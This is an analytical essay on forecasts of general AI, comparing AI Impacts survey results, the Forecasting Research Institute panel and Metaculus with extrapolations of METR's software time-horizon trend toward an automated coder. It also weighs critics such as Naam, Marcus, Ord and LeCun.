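AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The two answers are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation.

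Slow adoption can't explain the gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation", because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents to the 2023 survey really expected people to have machines that could do everything better and leave them unused for generations. Similar people probably answered both questions, since AI Impacts assigns most of its questions at random. The gap may instead come from the wording. "Every task" may suggest an abstract level of ability, while "every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons, carpenters and judges, and the particular things that make their work hard to automate. This is a guess, and Portfolio reports that the researchers are unsure why the gap is so large. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and has since narrowed.

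This difference is a framing effect, meaning that people answer nearly the same question differently depending on how it is presented. It matters here because most people quote only the earlier date. In *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), AI Impacts acknowledged that leaving out the occupation answers biased its headline forecast. The choice of which answers to report can therefore change the date that "AI researchers expect" by half a century, and 2042 is best understood as the answer to one wording of the question.

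### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The definition does not specify how the system is built, so a product made of many specialised AI tools could qualify if people accepted it as one system.

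The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the panel's median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that the median date implies gives a 40% chance by 2050. If we spread the probability evenly between the published quartiles, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. But comparing the panel's 2050 directly with AI Impacts' 2042 understates the gap.

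AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date than the panel, even though HLMI is harder to reach in most respects. It includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The respondents also answered more than a year before the panel did. Differences in the definitions can't explain the earlier date, so the choice of respondents or how the question was asked must matter as well.

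Unusually, the institute's question asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. An expert who thinks a qualifying system will appear in 2045 but expects colleagues to argue about it for five years should therefore answer 2050. An earlier question on the same panel, about slow, moderate and rapid progress, also asked people to predict what panellists would choose. Critics objected that this differs from predicting what will happen. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the institute revised its report in response.

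### The record of such forecasts

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting general AI, since it has not arrived by any agreed standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the most important limit on expert surveys. We can check only forecasts of intermediate milestones, which have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

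When somebody created the market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. That date has passed and the question is still open, so the forecast was too early. A median should be too early about half the time, so one miss does not discredit it, but this miss shows that forecasters underestimated how hard it would be either to meet the criteria or to get anyone to test them.

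The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated the pace of progress on a nearer-term question. It forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate on software tasks. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was most of the increase the experts had forecast for a period of more than eight months.

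Forecasters did better with a set of questions about 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue growth. They also expected HLMI early, with a median of 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is not much evidence for that date, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* raises a similar doubt about superforecasters, who earned their reputation by forecasting current events a few months or years ahead.

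The review also reports that older predictions tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, although the data behind this finding are limited. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast distance to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the expected date moved closer. The last two figures fall within the 15-to-25-year range, and later surveys will show whether the distance stays there. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents put an even chance of HLMI at 2040 to 2050. That is close to the 2024 forecast, but respondents in 2016 and 2022 gave later dates, so the surveys have not agreed consistently over time.

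### Who answers

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for its newest survey and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. With so low a response rate, the views of those who answered may differ from those of the people who did not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part after reading the questions, which he thought reflected the outlook of people worried about extinction.

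AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a reasonable defence of its survey method. The organisers wrote individually to every author they could reach, paid respondents, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. However, this defence mostly concerns estimates of risk and applies less to forecasts of dates.

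Some of the known biases make the survey's forecast dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023 and expected HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. Company researchers may see the next generation of models sooner, but their work and often their income depend on fast progress. The whole field may share a milder version of that bias, since people who doubt that AI has much potential are less likely to make a career of it. Some of these effects make the forecast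 dates too late and others make them too early, and nobody has measured them well enough to correct the dates.

Members of each group disagree with each other at least as much as the groups do. In a 2025 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

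Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five years, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental discovery. The sample is small and the poll provides little information about how representative it is, so the percentages deserve little weight. However, the poll gave respondents a definition of AGI, and they still disagreed about whether current systems met it.

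### Where contextual understanding comes in

None of these questions is explicitly about contextual understanding, but some of the criteria come close to testing parts of it. Montezuma's Revenge tests learning from experience, though the game is famous and a model may have read complete guides to it. Winograd schemas test whether a system can infer what a sentence implies, but only within one or two lines of text. The Cybernews definition required an AGI to do tasks outside its original training, which covers new kinds of work but not the details of a particular workplace.

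A system could therefore meet all four criteria for weakly general AI and still need to be given the expense policy again every month. Metaculus's date of September 2027 does not forecast when systems will stop needing that reminder. HLMI implicitly requires contextual understanding, because "every task" includes noticing that the manager should not approve their own claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition nearly requires it too, since leading professionals in most occupations rely on knowledge of clients, colleagues and past decisions. But a system needs to outperform those professionals on only 90% of tasks, and the expense claims that require unprompted judgement could easily be in the other 10%.

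## Forecasts from capability trends

Forecasters can measure how models have improved and extend the trend, rather than surveying people to predict a date. This at least makes the assumptions easier to check. The best-known example is the trend in METR's time horizon on software tasks.

### How METR derives a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the shortest, a person takes a few seconds to pick out a shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. The method has three steps:

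1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For some tasks, researchers estimate the length instead.
2. An agent attempts each task about eight times. Software scores the results, which METR converts to success or failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task.

The curve is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

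where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and an agent usually finishes them faster than a person would. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore turn only some of its failures into successes.

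In the 2025 paper, horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

### The latest usable value

The highest usable value on the expanded set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026 is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview evaluated in March 2026. The interval around this estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

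To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in its set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds that it has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people.

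METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that progress remains fast but is getting harder to measure. METR's update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

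Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, recently estimated that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Ramez Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd calculated this from Anthropic's own index of model capabilities. The estimate therefore assumes that the old relationship between such scores and time horizons still holds, and is not a new measurement of long tasks.

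### From 16 hours to a working month

The table below shows when the 50% horizon would reach a working month, counting from mid-March 2026 and starting from 16 hours or from either end of the interval. These dates are calculated from doubling times and are not METR's forecasts. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America puts it at four months.

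| Doubling time | Starting from 8.5 hours | Starting from 16 hours | Starting from 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Four months | August 2027 | May 2027 | September 2026 |
| 196 days | July 2028 | January 2028 | January 2027 |

The uncertain starting point matters about as much as the choice of trend. The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, which take eight months at the fastest rate and 17 months at the slowest. Two of the dates have already passed, and Todd's estimate suggests that models had not reached a month by then. The 89-day rate may also be a little too fast, because in March METR corrected an error that affected its measurements of recent models.

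Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025, and their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. Even the slowest rate now gives an earlier date when extrapolated from a horizon of 16 hours, because horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend. Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative.

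It is also unclear whether each doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

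This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so most of that increase was across the easy range. But the easy range can't explain the later rise from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in 14 months. Outside that range, Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily, which gives some support to extrapolating the trend, though not as far as month-long tasks.

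A system with a one-month horizon would not count as AGI by most definitions. METR's tasks mainly involve software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The dates in the table therefore can't be compared directly with the survey medians, which cover a much wider range of work.

### Half the time or four times in five

Much of the disagreement about these results concerns reliability. Mythos's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only 3.1 hours at 80%. The gap was proportionally larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports first estimates for the model of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, with the 80% figure about the same as for older models. A large rise in the 50% horizon can therefore come with little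 improvement in reliability on shorter tasks.

Over the longer run, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Growing from 3.1 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 5.8 doublings. If the two horizons keep growing at the same rate, with each doubling taking four months, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in early 2028, around nine months after the 50% horizon.

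Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and asks for results at 95% or 99%. METR's curve allows a rough estimate of them. For Mythos to succeed 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) rather than 50% (even odds), tasks had to be about 5.2 times shorter. On the curve, each further fourfold increase in the odds requires tasks to be shorter by the same factor. Mythos would then succeed 94% of the time (16 to 1) on tasks of about 36 minutes, and 98.5% of the time (64 to 1) on tasks of about seven minutes.

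These figures extend the curve well beyond what METR can measure. At very high success rates, a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Still, the calculation shows why the same model can look very capable to a programmer who tests its work and discards the failures, but much less capable to a firm that wants to pay expense claims without checking them.

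### Newcomers and insiders

METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who usually have no history with the project and get the same instructions as the AI agent. METR compares these people to new employees or freelance contractors, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the code matters, using a small set of changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make the changes than the software's maintainers did. AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer between about 50 minutes and 3 hours.

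The same ratio would delay the forecast date for work that takes an insider a month. A newcomer would need 5 to 18 times as long, which adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the date would move from May 2027 to between February and September 2028. This probably overstates the delay, because the ratio comes from small fixes. A contractor who spends most of a day learning how a program works before making a one-hour change would not have to learn it again every day for a month.

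An agent could have a one-month horizon on METR's tasks and still forget the finance director's corrections before the next batch of claims, because the tasks are self-contained and each run starts afresh. Even so, an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up a job's context as an employee does. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful at around that time, and a long task can require this kind of learning. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

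The results are even weaker evidence about whether an agent notices what nobody has pointed out. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or surroundings that change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, and they struggled when they had to look for relevant information without being prompted. But they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, so the study found no sign that progress on messy work had stalled.

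METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they come closer to testing whether a model can decide what a situation requires than automatically checked programming tasks do.

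Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people for the human side of the comparison. On the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR calculated the task lengths from those successes. These problems make the exact number of hours uncertain. They affect the growth rate less, because every model is measured against the same human times, unless the errors are worse for long tasks than for short ones.

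### From horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project tries to use these trends to predict when there will be an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Witkin quotes the project as calling METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The project also considers how much AI speeds up coding and how quickly AI companies' revenue is growing.

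Forecasters first have to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. No experiment gives the answer, and the choice has a large effect on the forecast date. If the requirement is a working year, or about 2,000 hours, a horizon of 16 hours has to double seven times. At four months per doubling, it would get there around July 2028. If a working month were enough, the date would be May 2027.

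The coding speed-up matters because AI that helps programmers build the next model could shorten the doubling time. If the doubling time fell from four months to two at the start of 2027, for example, the same 2,000-hour horizon would arrive around October 2027 instead of July 2028. But a fast recent trend may already include some help from AI, so a forecaster who adds a further speed-up could count that help twice.

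The best outside evidence on the size of this effect comes from METR's review of Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use.

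Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, and some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The answers could also be consistent with a much smaller effect on the company. If coding took up half of all research time and became 12 times faster, research as a whole would be only about 1.8 times faster (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)), because the other half would take as long as before.

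Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, less of the gain comes from AI, and the feedback the forecasts depend on is weaker.

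Unlike results on test tasks, revenue comes from paying customers, so it shows that people expect AI to be useful. But it also depends on prices, competition and available computing power, and it can grow while customers are still experimenting. McKinsey found no change in the share of companies reporting an effect on profit, which suggests that some customers are still experimenting.

### Naam's comparison with real research tasks

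Naam objects that these forecasts rely on benchmark tasks even though data on real work now exist. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds on research work inside their companies. He calculates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR-style horizons estimated from a general capability index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

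Some of this gap arises because newcomers take longer than insiders. OpenAI's researchers presumably judge a task's length by how long it would take someone who knows the company's systems. If a newcomer would need 5 to 18 times longer, a gap of about two to seven times remains for OpenAI. Messier tasks could account for some of the rest, which is Naam's main point.

The gap also looks smaller at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A 50% horizon at or just below that range is roughly four to eight times shorter than Mythos's 16 hours, so the difference between newcomers and insiders might explain most of the gap. This comparison slightly understates the gap, because the Mythos result is from March and OpenAI was using newer models by October.

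Naam also argues that real progress is much slower than the forecasts, and OpenAI's horizon at 80% success did grow slowly from June to October. Progress looks faster on longer tasks. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their success rate was therefore higher on tasks twice as long after seven months, which suggests a doubling time of less than seven months at that level of success. However, the kinds of task may have changed over that period, which could matter a lot because agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

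Naam's strongest evidence is about reliability. It is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of work a company can safely hand over, but it is weaker evidence that progress has slowed in general. He also says that the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold. That comparison needs care, because *AI 2027* assumed fast progress and recognised that benchmark times and real times could differ considerably.

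### Will the trend last?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. One possible cause is that developers can shift only so much of their computing power to reinforcement learning. It took up a small share at first, so they could increase it very quickly. If that share rises from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computing power even if the total stays fixed, but after that it can at most double unless the total grows. Growth would then depend on building more data centres or finding better methods.

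Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who expects a trend to stop should explain why. It suggests otherwise assuming that the trend is likely to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. A simple version of this rule gives a trend that has lasted T years a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years. For a seven-year trend, the chance of at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, close to the article's own figure.

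This rule is reasonable if nothing is known about the causes of a trend, but the argument about reinforcement learning includes one. It is uncertain whether that cause will slow progress soon. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major limits on methods, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in that conclusion, which covers one company for most of 2027 at best.

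Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. He has long argued that human-level AI needs a model of how the physical world works, which a system can't get from text alone. In September 2026 the magazine *Alliancy* quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Longer horizons on software tasks can't refute his argument, because software is unusually easy to describe in text and to check automatically. But they do show that language models can make substantial progress in at least one valuable field without the changes LeCun thinks necessary.

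Marcus thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses, and not from larger models. METR's results can't rule this out, because METR always tests a model together with its tools. But the models' own behaviour seems to have changed too. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, even though o1's failures were on harder tasks.
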